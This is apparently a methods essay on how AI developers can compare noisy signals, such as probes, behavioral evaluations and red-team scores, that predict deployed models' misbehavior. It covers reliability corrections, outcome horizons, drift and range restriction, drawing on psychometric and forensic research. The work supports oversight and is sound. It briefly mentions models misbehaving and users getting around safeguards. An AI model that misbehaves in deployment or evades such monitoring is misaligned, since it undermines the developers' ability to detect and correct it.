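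A latent-variable model estimates the true scores, the errors and the correlation together, so researchers don't have to divide by a separate reliability estimate. They still need to account for how the scores are scaled. As the earlier section on slopes explained, noise in a signal multiplies the slope by the signal's reliability. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) points out that if researchers rescale the estimated scores to a standard deviation of one, as they often do to compare predictors, noise multiplies the slope by only the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, dividing by the full reliability would then leave the slope 41% too large.

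A hierarchical Bayesian model goes further by starting with a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity. It can treat misbehavior as counts, allow for different numbers of runs per model, and include a term for each judge. It also keeps the correlation between −1 and 1. With few units, though, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Li and Ni tested a simpler relative of this approach, averaging the corrected correlation over many plausible values of each reliability. In their base case of 50 units, its squared error was 0.47, against 0.12 with no correction. When the true correlation was 0.8 instead of 0.4, its squared error was lower than with no correction, at 0.34 against 0.43. A method that pulls estimates upward will look good whenever the true correlation is high, and researchers can't tell from a small study whether it is.

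A full model could improve on this by ruling out reliabilities close to zero, if the developer has outside evidence against them, such as earlier runs of the same evaluation on similar models. It could also include a separate evaluation–production gap for each model, but estimating those gaps would require production data.

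## How the timing and length of the outcome period change the comparison

The examples so far have used a fixed reliability for the outcome. But the reliability of a misbehavior count depends on how long the developer keeps counting, and the correlation a signal can reach depends on when the counting starts. The *lag* is the time between measuring the signal and the start of the outcome period. The *window* is the length of that period, in days or in amount of use. Together they make up the *outcome horizon*. If a developer checks two signals over different horizons, the two predictions differ in difficulty, and the later outcome is not always harder to predict.

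### A longer lag lowers the correlation and a longer window raises it

During the lag, the models' true rates of misbehavior can change by different amounts, so a signal taken in January ranks the models less accurately for June. During the window, lucky and unlucky weeks average out. A simple model adds both effects to the attenuation formula:

observed r = true r at lag zero × s^lag × √(signal reliability × outcome reliability for that window)

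Here s is the *stability*, the correlation between the models' true rates in one month and their true rates a month later. If s is 0.95, the correlation over three months is 0.95³, or 0.86. Personality and intelligence researchers have long fitted this kind of curve to scores from tests taken years apart. *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies* (1993) shows that the curve is equivalent to a standard statistical model in which true scores drift at a steady pace and the tests' reliability stays constant.

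Suppose s is 0.95 a month, one week of outcomes has a reliability of 0.30, and the signal has no noise. The signal's correlation with outcomes in the week right after it was taken is √0.30, or 0.55, times the ideal correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, eight weeks of outcomes have a reliability of 0.774. If those eight weeks start three months after the signal was taken, the correlation is 0.95³ × √0.774, or 0.75, times the ideal.

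| Window | No lag | Three-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Eight weeks | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The eight-week outcome looks easier to predict than the first-week outcome, even though the models have had three months to change. It would lose this advantage only if the eight weeks started more than nine months after the signal.

The formula ignores drift inside the window. Allowing for drift lowers the 0.75 only to 0.73, but the effect is larger for longer windows. With no lag, the correlation in this example peaks at 0.88 of the ideal for a window of about sixteen weeks and falls to 0.81 for a full year, because in later months the models behave less and less as they did when the developer measured the signal.

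Differences of this size can easily reverse a ranking. In the opening case, the correlation with later misbehavior was 0.40 for the probe and 0.36 for the behavioral evaluation. Suppose the developer had checked the evaluation against the first week of use and the probe against the eight weeks that began three months later. Dividing each correlation by the matching entry in the table gives 0.66 for the evaluation and 0.53 for the probe, so the probe's lead came from its more favorable outcome period. If the periods had been swapped, the same observed correlations would give 0.73 for the probe and 0.48 for the evaluation.

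The outcome-only correction removes the effect of the window but not that of the lag. Dividing by s^lag also removes the effect of the lag, but this requires an estimate of s and assumes that both signals lose accuracy at the same rate.

### Rare misbehavior needs a lot of use to measure

Serious misbehavior is rare, so the outcome's reliability depends more on the amount of use than on the number of days. Suppose misbehavior averages 20 incidents per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply by the model), and true rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 10. If incidents are independent, the variance of a count equals its expected value.

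With 100,000 turns per model, the expected count is 20, so chance adds a variance of 20 to the true variance of 10², or 100. The reliability is 100/120, or 0.83. With 10,000 turns, the expected count is 2, with a variance of 2. Converting that count to a rate per 100,000 multiplies it by 10 and its variance by 100, so chance adds 200 and the reliability falls to 100/300, or 0.33. If a noise-free signal had a true correlation of 0.60, the observed correlation would be 0.55 in the larger study and 0.35 in the smaller one. In the smaller study, a model with an exactly average rate would have a 14% chance of showing no misbehavior.

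Incidents that come in bursts make the count even less reliable. If each episode of misbehavior lasts five turns in a row, the chance variance is five times as large, and the reliability with 100,000 turns falls from 0.83 to 0.50. A developer can avoid much of this loss by counting conversations that contain misbehavior instead of individual turns.

### Telling drift from noise

To use the stability model, a developer needs separate values for reliability and stability, and a single retest can't provide them. Suppose an evaluation repeated after three months correlates 0.514 with the first run. The evaluation could be noisy while the models haven't changed, or it could be precise while the models have changed a lot.

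In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third occasion can separate the two. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) explains the method. Change accumulates from one occasion to the next, whereas noise lowers the correlation between any two occasions by the same factor however far apart they are. If reliability is constant, then

r₁₂ = reliability × stability from the first occasion to the second

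r₂₃ = reliability × stability from the second occasion to the third

r₁₃ = reliability × both stabilities

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If the developer runs the evaluation again after another three months and finds r₂₃ = 0.514 and r₁₃ = 0.441, the reliability is 0.60. The stability is 0.441 / 0.514 = 0.86 over three months, or 0.95 per month.

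Replication Index applies the formula to an American survey that measured the same people's personalities three times over about twenty years. For neuroticism, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.80 over ten years and 0.72 over twenty, which gives a reliability of 0.87 and a twenty-year stability of 0.83. The method can also produce impossible values. For the tendency to agree with any statement, the correlations were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.54, which gives a stability of 1.04, above the maximum of 1. Such results would be common with a couple of dozen AI models instead of a large survey.

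The psychologist James Conley, whose 1984 study the article revisits, replied that the survey probably overstated stability because people answered the same questionnaire each time. An evaluator who reuses the same prompts may also overstate stability, because Heise's formula counts any recurring effect of the prompts' wording as true score. Writing new scenarios of the same kind for each occasion avoids this.

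Three occasions are also too few to check whether change follows the s^lag curve. Conley estimated the stability of intelligence test scores at 0.99 a year, which implies a correlation of 0.55 after 59 years. A study that tested people at age 11 and again at 70 found 0.67, probably in part because some differences between people never fade. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) combined many retest studies using a model that separates stable influences, changing influences and unreliable variance. Stable influences accounted for 83% of the reliable variance in personality traits. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, changing influences accounted for 42% to 56%.

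With a permanent component, the stability formula becomes

stability over a lag = stable share + (1 − stable share) × s^lag

where s now applies only to the changing part. Suppose half of the true variance in misbehavior is permanent and the other half has a stability of 0.90 a month. Overall stability is then 0.95 after one month and 0.905 after two, almost the same as under the simpler model with s = 0.95. But after a year it is 0.64 instead of 0.54, and after three years 0.51 instead of 0.16. A developer who measures stability over a couple of months therefore can't safely extrapolate it to a year.

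### How validity changes over time in studies of people

Psychologists have much longer records of prediction than AI researchers do, and have found that ability tests usually predict early performance better than later performance. *Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) collected 54 sequences of correlations between one test and performance on at least three occasions. The correlation fell over time in 44 of them, and the average drop across all 54 was 0.15.

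Correcting for noise in the performance measures made the fall in validity steeper in 25 of the 31 sequences where Hulin and colleagues could do it. Among sequences that they could also correct for changes in the spread of performance, the median drop was 0.29. These figures may exaggerate the decline. About 90% of the studies reported no reliabilities, so the researchers used the correlation between neighboring trials instead, which reflects real change as well as noise. If people's relative performance shifts most while they are learning, this correlation is lowest in the early trials, and the correction raises the early validities most.

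Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the studies followed people in jobs. Many used laboratory tasks, such as tracking a moving target, and used an hour of practice to represent the passage of time. There is good evidence that validity often declines, but a rate of decline from those tasks would be a poor guide to the rate in workplaces, let alone in AI models.

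An exception in the data is more informative for comparing signals than the average. Across more than twenty law schools, admission test scores predicted grades less well in each successive year, while undergraduate grades predicted them about equally well throughout. Both signals predicted the same outcomes for the same students, so noise in the outcome can't explain the difference. The gap between their correlations depended on the year of the comparison, and no single value of s could correct both correlations.

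An even sharper example comes from the START, a checklist for judging the risk of violence on which staff rate a psychiatric patient's vulnerabilities and strengths. In *Dynamic relationship between multiple START assessments and violent incidents over time*, the first assessments of 46 patients predicted violence over the whole follow-up with an AUROC of 0.75 for strengths and 0.69 for vulnerabilities. When all 475 assessments were used to predict violence in the next 30 days, vulnerabilities reached 0.74 and strengths only 0.55, hardly better than guessing. A hospital choosing between the two scales would therefore have chosen differently depending on which analysis it read. However, the first comparison has wide margins of error, and the unit changed from patients to assessments, so the different time horizons may not explain the whole reversal.

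In *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, Lee, Babchishin and colleagues studied 4,221 men under supervision in British Columbia after convictions for sexual offenses. They measured accuracy with Harrell's C, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen people reoffends first. Like an AUROC, it is 0.5 for guessing. For new sexual offenses, the STABLE-2007 risk scale had a C of 0.79 when they counted only offenses within 30 days of an assessment and 0.70 when they counted offenses within 180 days.

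This apparent decay is hard to interpret because the longer period lengthens both the window and the typical gap between assessment and offense. The 30-day figure also rests on only 24 men who reoffended, and its 95% interval, 0.62 to 0.97, includes the 180-day figure of 0.70. Better evidence that fresh assessments help comes from the ACUTE-2007, a shorter scale that officers fill in about once a month. Over 180 days, its C for sexual offenses was 0.63 using each man's first score and 0.67 using his latest, and the updated scores fitted the data much better.

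Researchers need to keep the starting point fixed to see the effect of the window's length alone. Gray and Viljoen (2023) did this in *Violence and Suicidal/Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Adolescents Undergoing Residential Treatment*, following 87 adolescents from their first assessments. The vulnerability score from the START's adolescent version predicted self-injury with an AUROC of 0.58 over 30 days, 0.69 over 90 and 0.74 over 180. Averaging out noise would produce this pattern, although only 16 of the adolescents injured themselves. For violence, the same score's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and then fell to 0.56.

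Comparisons across studies are less clear. *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* (Andrews, Bonta and colleagues, 2011) found that a widely used family of offender risk scales predicted better in studies with longer follow-up. Follow-up length and the investigators' allegiance to the scales together raised the average correlation from the 0.20s to the 0.40s, but neither effect remained significant after controlling for whether a study was Canadian. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), a review of 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals, found no difference in AUROC between short, medium and long follow-ups.

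Timing could still matter despite that null result. A longer follow-up brings both more drift and more averaging, which can cancel out, and studies with different follow-ups also differ in their patients, tools and records. Of the 46 studies that stated their follow-up, which ranged from 3 months to 16 years, only nine reported accuracy at more than one time. Comparisons within a single study are few and mostly small, but they are better designed to detect an effect of timing.

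### What drifts in an AI system

Hulin and colleagues discuss two main explanations for declining validity. People's abilities may change as they practice, or the task may call for different abilities once they have learned it. AI systems have equivalents of both, because a company can change the model and its users can change what they ask it to do.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behavior as a function of three things. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The second is the scaffolding, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the company), memory, search and tools. The third is the context of use, meaning the users, their tasks and the oversight they work under. Any of the three can change between a signal and its outcome:

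- A company may replace the weights behind a product without announcing it.
- An edited system prompt can change what the model refuses.
- A new tool, such as access to email, makes new kinds of misbehavior possible.
- Usage shifts when a product attracts programmers instead of students, or when users discover a new way around its safeguards.

Even when every model gets the same change, stability falls if the change affects some models more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four scaffolds on three leading models. Instructions to help users check the model's answers raised one model to the top score on that behavior and had no measurable effect on another. If a company added such instructions to all its products after measuring a signal, the models' ranking could change without any new training.

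The s^lag model fits these changes less well than it fits human aging, which happens a little every month. An AI model with fixed weights and a fixed system prompt changes only through its use until someone edits it, and then it can change suddenly. A monthly stability of 0.95 could reflect slow drift in usage or a rare update that reorders much of the ranking. If the cause is a rare update, the developer would do better to record update dates and end the outcome window at each one than to multiply by an average rate of decay.

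A developer can also lower a predictor's correlation with later misbehavior by acting on its score. If the company responds to a high red-team score with stronger safeguards, the model may misbehave less than the score predicted. Ogonah and colleagues raise the same problem for hospitals, where staff supervise high-risk patients more closely. Supervision and readmission also reduce patients' opportunities to offend, much as restricting a model's tools reduces its opportunities to misbehave. Studies need to report such measures because a longer lag leaves more time for them.

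### Making outcome periods comparable

The simplest remedy is for the developer to measure all the signals at about the same time and compare them with one record of misbehavior over a fixed period. The lag and the window are then the same for every signal, so any remaining difference in how fast the signals lose accuracy is a real property of the signals over that horizon. Reporting the correlations at several horizons shows whether the ranking depends on the horizon chosen. If some signals were measured earlier than others, the developer can measure those again.

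If some models get more use than others, observing them all for the same length of time doesn't make their outcomes comparable. Suppose two models each misbehave once per 100,000 turns on average. Over the same month, one handles 100,000 turns and the other 10,000. The first has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once, and the second about 10%. With a yes-or-no outcome, the busier model would look worse far more often, and a signal correlated with popularity would seem to predict misbehavior.

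Dividing each model's count by its number of turns makes the rates comparable on average but leaves some much noisier than others. Sampling the same number of turns from every model avoids this but discards data from the most-used models. A count regression can use all the data by treating each model's expected count as its rate multiplied by its number of turns, and it gives less weight to rates based on few turns.

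Harris, Rice and colleagues (2003), in *A Multisite Comparison of Actuarial Risk Instruments for Sex Offenders*, report that four risk tools performed better when follow-up time was fixed and fewer assessment items were missing. One tool reached an AUROC of 0.84 when both conditions were met, but that figure doesn't show how much the fixed follow-up time contributed.

When equal follow-up is impossible, time-to-event methods use the time until misbehavior instead of a yes-or-no label. A unit that has not misbehaved when observation ends counts as having lasted *at least* that long. Flores, Cohen and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches and set out the usual pairings: logistic regression with AUROC for fixed follow-up, and Cox regression with Harrell's C for variable follow-up. Cox regression estimates how much each extra point on a signal multiplies the rate of misbehavior among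 units still under observation. For AI models, the number of turns will often be a better measure of time than the date.

Gray and Viljoen followed adolescents for between 30 and 818 days. An ordinary AUROC does not account for this variation, so they used a time-dependent AUROC, which compares those who had been violent by a given day with those who had not. This method can't make up for missing observations. For one risk score, the AUROC for violence was 0.69 at 90 days and 0.24 at 180 days (interval 0.16 to 0.76). Only 15 of the 87 adolescents remained under observation beyond 180 days, so the drop is weak evidence about how well the score predicts violence.

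Methods that stop at the first event also discard later events. In the same study, 30 adolescents committed 91 violent acts, so an analysis of first acts would ignore 61 of them. Gray and Viljoen used a version of Cox regression that includes repeated events and their order. A developer whose models misbehave many times would need a similar method or a count regression, because the time to the first incident is weak evidence of a model's long-run rate of misbehavior.

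Standard time-to-event methods assume that, given the signals in the analysis, observation ends for reasons unrelated to the risk of misbehavior. That assumption fails if a company withdraws a model because staff noticed early signs of trouble. The model then leaves the data after little use and with few recorded incidents, just when its rate of misbehavior may be rising, so a signal that correctly marked it as dangerous looks less predictive than it is. The developer should record why observation of each model ended and check whether the ranking of signals changes under different assumptions about what the withdrawn models would have done.

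## Whether and when to adjust: the argument and its objections

A developer may have good reliability estimates, unrelated errors and one outcome horizon for every signal, and still not know which correlations to compare. In the three-signal example, that choice decides the winner. The probe is ahead of the behavioral evaluation and the red-team score on the observed correlations, but it comes last after the full correction. The argument for ranking signals by the full correction has four premises and a conclusion:

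1. A comparison of signals should concern what the signals measure.
2. Random error is no part of what a signal measures.
3. Researchers can estimate how much random error each signal contains.
4. The errors in one measurement are independent of the errors in the others.
5. Therefore, researchers should compare signals by their corrected correlations.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 2 to 4 hold in some studies but not in others. Premise 1 is the most problematic, and whether it holds depends on how the developer wants to use the answer.

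### What is left after removing the error

Evaluators decide what counts as random error when they choose the replicates, so one can fairly object that premise 2 rests on their decision and not on a fact about the signal. But readers can inspect that decision. A corrected correlation describes a signal averaged over a particular set of wordings, judges or seeds, and anyone who cares about a different average can choose different replicates.

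Variation between runs may also contain information. Take two models whose transcripts a judge scores for harm from 0 to 100. One model scores 20 every time. The other scores 0 in four runs out of five and 100 in the fifth. Both have a true score of 20, but only the second ever does anything disastrous. Correcting the average harm score treats the second model's swings as noise, so it doesn't reveal this difference. The developer can capture it by using the share of runs that score above 90 as a separate signal, with its own true score and reliability.

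Borsboom and Mellenbergh raise a deeper problem in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002). They were answering a 1999 paper by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who wanted researchers to correct for attenuation routinely when testing theories. Borsboom and Mellenbergh object that a corrected correlation is between the true scores of two particular measurements, not between *constructs*, the underlying properties, such as intelligence, that psychologists want to study. The true scores may not reflect any such property.

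This objection is correct, but it affects the wording of the conclusion more than the calculation. After a full correction, the developer can say that this evaluation, averaged over many runs, would track the outcome more closely than this probe. That does not show that behavior in tests reveals more about future misbehavior than internal activations do, since a better probe might reverse the result.

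Borsboom and Mellenbergh also want researchers to correct for error with modern test models instead of the classical formula. One advantage is that these models can check whether the parts of a test measure the same thing, which is doubtful for the four benchmarks in Gringras's combined safety score.

### Estimating the error and keeping it independent

Premise 3 often fails in small studies of noisy signals. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated laboratory tests of self-control with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. But a rough estimate of reliability can still settle a ranking, because the break-even rule often leaves some room for error.

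Using a reliability from the wrong population is harder to notice than using an imprecise one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-estimated how well hiring methods predict job performance, assuming a reliability of 0.60 for the performance measures. One method was the assessment center, in which candidates work through simulated tasks. Employers use it mainly to choose managers, and newer research estimated the reliability of managers' performance measures at 0.46.

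Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, redid the calculation with the lower figure. The estimated validity of assessment centers rose from 0.29 to 0.33, which moved them from eighth place to a tie for fourth, although nobody had collected new data on how well they predict performance. A developer could make the same mistake by estimating a judge's reliability on ordinary chats and applying it to counts of misbehavior in long coding sessions.

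Evaluators have more control over premise 4, because they choose the judges and the prompts. When they can't use separate ones, they can test for a suspected common influence. Psychologists have worried, for example, that ratings by coworkers reflect friendship more than ability. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) cites studies that statistically removed the effect of friendship and found that the ratings predicted performance as well as before. An evaluator who suspects that a judge gives blunt models lower scores could measure the bluntness of each model's writing and remove its effect in the same way. This only tests for influences that someone has thought of, so it protects less well than using a different judge.

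### Choosing a tool as it stands

Premise 1 is false for a developer who has to choose among existing tools. That developer will act on the signal's actual readings, errors included, so they need to know how well those readings predict misbehavior.

Schmidt and Hunter's paper contains a formula that makes this precise. The paper summarizes 85 years of research on 19 ways to choose employees. The gain from switching to a better method is

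gain per hire = increase in validity × standard deviation of job performance × average score of those hired

The average score is measured in standard deviations above the average applicant's score. Validity here means the correlation between job performance and the score an applicant actually gets, because an employer can't hire people based on their true scores.

The same formula applies to a developer who can apply extra safeguards to only a fifth of its models and picks those with the highest readings. If readings follow a normal curve, the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose true rates of misbehavior have a standard deviation of 10 incidents per 100,000 turns. The probe's correlation with the true outcome is 0.50, so the models it selects will average 1.40 × 0.50 × 10 = 7.0 more incidents per 100,000 turns than the average model. The evaluation's correlation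 is 0.45, so the models it selects will average 6.3 more. A developer who used the fully corrected 0.64 would expect the evaluation's selection to average 9.0 more, choose the evaluation over the probe, and apply the safeguards to a less dangerous set of models.

This calculation should correct for error in the outcome, because safeguards prevent actual misbehavior, not the judge's mistakes about it. Schmidt and Hunter follow the same reasoning when they correct for error in the measures of job performance but not in the hiring methods. *Correction for attenuation* gives the general rule, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford: when predicting a true score from an observed score, one should correct only for error in the thing being predicted.

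The same principle applies when two signals are used together. In the three-signal example, the probe would be redundant if the evaluation were perfectly repeatable, because the probe's true scores add nothing to the evaluation's. But the developer has only one noisy run of the evaluation, and the probe is worth adding because it compensates for some of that noise. The best weighted combination of the two has an observed correlation of 0.43 with the outcome, compared with 0.36 for the evaluation alone.

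When Schmidt and Hunter combined hiring methods, they took care to use the correlation an employer would find between the actual scores. The fully corrected correlation between coworkers' ratings and ability tests is about 0.55. They multiplied it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.91 and 0.90) to get 0.50.

Much of the dispute about whether to correct comes from confusing this purpose with others. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* summarizes the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's 1996 position that correcting a correlation does not improve a measure or help it predict anything, and is no substitute for measuring precisely. Muchinsky adds that corrected values are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are unsuitable for significance tests. These points are true, and they are a good reason not to buy a tool because of its corrected correlation.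 But Muchinsky also says that the correction helps researchers find out whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to work on next.

### Choosing which tool to improve

A noisy tool may be worth improving, and the easiest improvement is usually to run it more often. The expected correlation for the average of *k* runs is

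expected r = observed r × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability))

Four runs would raise the evaluation's expected correlation to 0.46, as calculated earlier, and the red-team score's from 0.30 to 0.42. Both would then exceed the probe's 0.40. If the developer also took four probe readings, the probe's correlation would rise to 0.42, equal to the red-team score's.

Comparing tools on the same budget is usually fairer than comparing them on the same number of runs, because some cost much more to run than others. The next table uses invented prices of $100 for a probe reading on newly generated text, $500 for a run of the evaluation and $1,000 for a red-team run.

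| Budget per model | Probe | Behavioral evaluation | Red-team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| $2,000 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| $4,000 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| $16,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

At $1,000 the probe and the evaluation are tied, and at $2,000 the evaluation is ahead. The red-team score does not match the probe until $4,000. The signals rank in the same order in the bottom row as under the full correction, because both describe signals without random error. The full correction therefore compares the signals as if the budget were unlimited. In the bottom row the red-team score looks almost as good as the evaluation, but a developer with $2,000 to spend on each model would do much better with the evaluation.

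Psychologists also average measurements to improve them. Schmidt and Hunter report that employers who use coworkers' ratings usually average several raters, which makes the ratings more reliable and therefore more valid. Schmidt and Hunter put the reliability of a ten-rater average at 0.91, which implies about 0.50 for a single rater. In their list, coworkers' ratings have a validity of 0.49, compared with 0.38 for unstructured interviews. If the 0.49 came from groups of ten, a single coworker's rating would have a validity of about 0.36, lower than the interview's. The rank of coworkers' ratings in the list therefore depends on how many coworkers the employer asks.

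Repeated measurement is much easier with AI models than with people, who remember the questions, get tired and improve with practice. Psychometricians therefore had to define a person's true score through a thought experiment in which someone brainwashes the person after each test so that the next attempt starts afresh. If a model has fixed weights and keeps no memory between conversations, evaluators can come close to this by starting a new conversation for each test, and they can repeat the test a hundred times in an afternoon.

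Evaluators also need repeated measurements more than psychologists do. *A standard for test reliability in group research* explains that psychologists who only want to establish that a correlation is not zero can make up for a noisy test by recruiting more people. A developer comparing models can't add a thousand more models. Extra runs can't make up for having few models, but they do remove one source of uncertainty that the developer can control.

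### When more runs stop helping

The table assumes that each new run has new errors, which is not true if the evaluator reuses the same prompts. With the variances from the earlier example of an evaluation with several wordings, four runs that each use a new wording raise the expected correlation to 0.46, while four runs of the same wording raise it only to 0.38. Even unlimited runs of the same wording would raise it only to 0.39, which is not enough to overtake a single reading of the probe.

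A biased judge sets a limit that is harder to detect. Suppose that 5 of the 21 points of true variance in that example come from one judge's reactions to the models' writing styles and are unrelated to the outcome. These reactions recur in every run and with every wording, so they look like real differences between models. With this judge, the evaluation's correlation with the outcome can't go above 0.51, however many runs the developer does. Averaging over enough different judges would remove the 5 points and raise the limit to 0.58. An evaluator who has always used the same judge couldn't know that this improvement was available.

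After the first four runs, making the evaluation perfectly repeatable could raise its correlation by only another 0.05, even if every run uses a new wording. At that point the developer would probably gain more by writing scenarios that are closer to real use.

### Learning which property tracks misbehavior

Researchers sometimes want to know which property of a model is most closely related to later misbehavior, whatever tool measures it. Premise 1 holds for them, so the full correction is the right one if the other premises also hold. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* used the correction this way to find out how far the amount of a gene's messenger RNA determines the amount of protein in yeast cells. The biologists wanted to understand that relationship, which was hidden by noise in both measurements, rather than to choose a laboratory test.

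In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) faced a problem much like comparing noisy behavioral tests with steadier signals. They studied self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior to serve long-term goals, by giving 522 online participants 22 questionnaires and 37 laboratory tasks. Psychologists use most of these measures to study self-regulation and related traits. The participants also reported on their drinking, smoking, health and income, and 150 of them repeated all the tests within four months. The questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.80, and the tasks only 0.45.

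The questionnaires explained 10% of the variance in the real-life outcomes on average, compared with 1% for the tasks. The difference in reliability is far too small to explain this gap. Correcting for noise in a predictor means dividing the share of variance it explains, which is the square of its correlation with the outcome, by its reliability. Treating each group of tests as a single predictor gives roughly 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5% for the questionnaires and 0.01 / 0.45 = 2% for the tasks. By the break-even rule, noise could account for the whole gap only if the tasks were no more than a tenth as reliable as the questionnaires.

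Eisenberg and colleagues also tested this more directly. They combined 129 measurements from the tasks into five scores that were highly reliable, and those scores explained only the 1%. In this study, better repeatability did not make the tasks predictive, which suggests that they measure something with little bearing on these outcomes. Developers likewise can't assume that a noisy evaluation would predict well if it were made more reliable.

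Another comparison using the same data measured how well a small number of underlying factors could reproduce people's scores on the individual tests. Before correction, the factors explained 58% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 23% in the task scores. Correction raised these figures to 86% and 68%, so noise had caused about half of the gap. Low reliability is a reason to check whether noise explains a difference, but it is not evidence that it does.

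The study also does not establish that questionnaires measure the more important property, because the outcomes were self-reports too. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that someone who drinks heavily may conclude from this that they are impulsive, and say so in a questionnaire. The questionnaire would then be an indirect report of the drinking. Correcting for random error can't remove this overlap. An AI study that compared models' self-reports with behavioral evaluations would have the same weakness if its outcome measure were the models' own accounts of what they had done.

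### How a different correction reordered hiring tests

Schmidt and Hunter's list shows how much can depend on a correction once people rely on it. Other papers cited it more than 6,500 times, and it made ability tests the centerpiece of advice on hiring. Sackett and colleagues' revision changed both the values and their order:

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
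| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Some of the changes came from newer data, but the largest general cause was a correction for *range restriction*. Employers only learn how well people perform if they hire them. If they hire applicants with high test scores, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which lowers the correlation between score and performance. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much less the employees' scores vary.

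They usually knew this only for studies that had tested applicants and then followed those who were hired, and they applied the average correction from those studies to all the others. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Sackett and colleagues calculate that these employees' scores are usually almost as spread out as applicants' scores, so the correction was far too large for these studies, a mistake that had gone unnoticed for decades.

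Sackett and colleagues conclude that researchers should not correct for range restriction without a sound basis for estimating it, a rule they call the "principle of conservative estimation". Oh, Le and Roth replied that restriction can also matter in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the employer hired a tenth or fewer of the applicants using something that correlates above 0.70 with the test. They find it implausible that the typical study met both conditions. Those who want the larger correction do seem to bear the burden of proof, although leaving a correlation uncorrected also assumes that there was no restriction.

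AI developers can easily create range restriction themselves. If a company releases only models with low red-team scores, it will never learn how much the others would have misbehaved in use. Suppose that the scores of released models have half the standard deviation of the scores of all candidates. The standard formula then raises the red-team score's observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.53:

corrected r = *U*r / √(1 + r² × (*U*² − 1))

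Here *U*, the standard deviation among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among released models, is 2. If the developer did not use the probe or the evaluation to decide which models to release, their correlations need less correction than the red-team score's, and the red-team score could move from last place to first. But if release decisions hardly depended on the red-team score, and the developer borrowed the value of *U* from another company, that lead would be an artifact of the correction.

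The error in the hiring literature also affected decisions about combining tests. Sackett and colleagues calculated that leaving the ability test out of a set of six methods lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. The inflated estimate was much of the reason employers had faced a painful choice about using ability tests, which also show the largest average difference between Black and white applicants of any method on the list.

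Changes in the outcome being predicted can matter as much as changes in the correction. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which put the validity of ability tests at 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. That would move them from fifth to twelfth in the ranking. The researchers who did the analysis suggest that performance at work now depends more on teamwork and less on the individual output that factories used to measure. Likewise, a measure that predicts misbehavior in chatbots may predict it poorly in agents that work in groups.

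### What a comparison should report

Schmidt and Hunter printed only corrected values, so their readers could not see how much of each figure came from the data and how much from the corrections. Sackett and colleagues printed the observed values next to the corrected ones. Comparisons of AI signals should do the same and should state which decision each corrected value is for. With 80 units and two replicates of every measurement, a report on the three signals might look like this (the ranges are 95% intervals):

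| | Probe | Behavioral evaluation | Red-team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed r | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.57) | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.54) | 0.30 (0.09 to 0.49) |
| Signal reliability | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.93) | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.65) | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.54) |
| To choose a tool now: outcome-only correction | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| To choose a tool to improve: expected r at $2,000 per model | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| To compare properties: full correction | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.625 |

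The evaluation would lose its lead after correction if its reliability were 0.73 or higher. The intervals show that its reliability is almost certainly lower, so better reliability estimates would not help much with that comparison. The observed correlations are far less certain, and even 80 units are too few to establish which signal is best for any of the three purposes. A report should therefore also give an interval for the difference between each pair of signals, on the same scale as the comparison it supports.

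Readers of the table need to know the number and kind of units, what changed between replicates, and whether the signals and the outcome shared any judges or prompts. They also need to know the outcome's reliability and horizon, for example that counting began a month after the measurements and covered 100,000 turns per model. If the horizon differed between signals, that difference belongs next to the correlations, not in an appendix.

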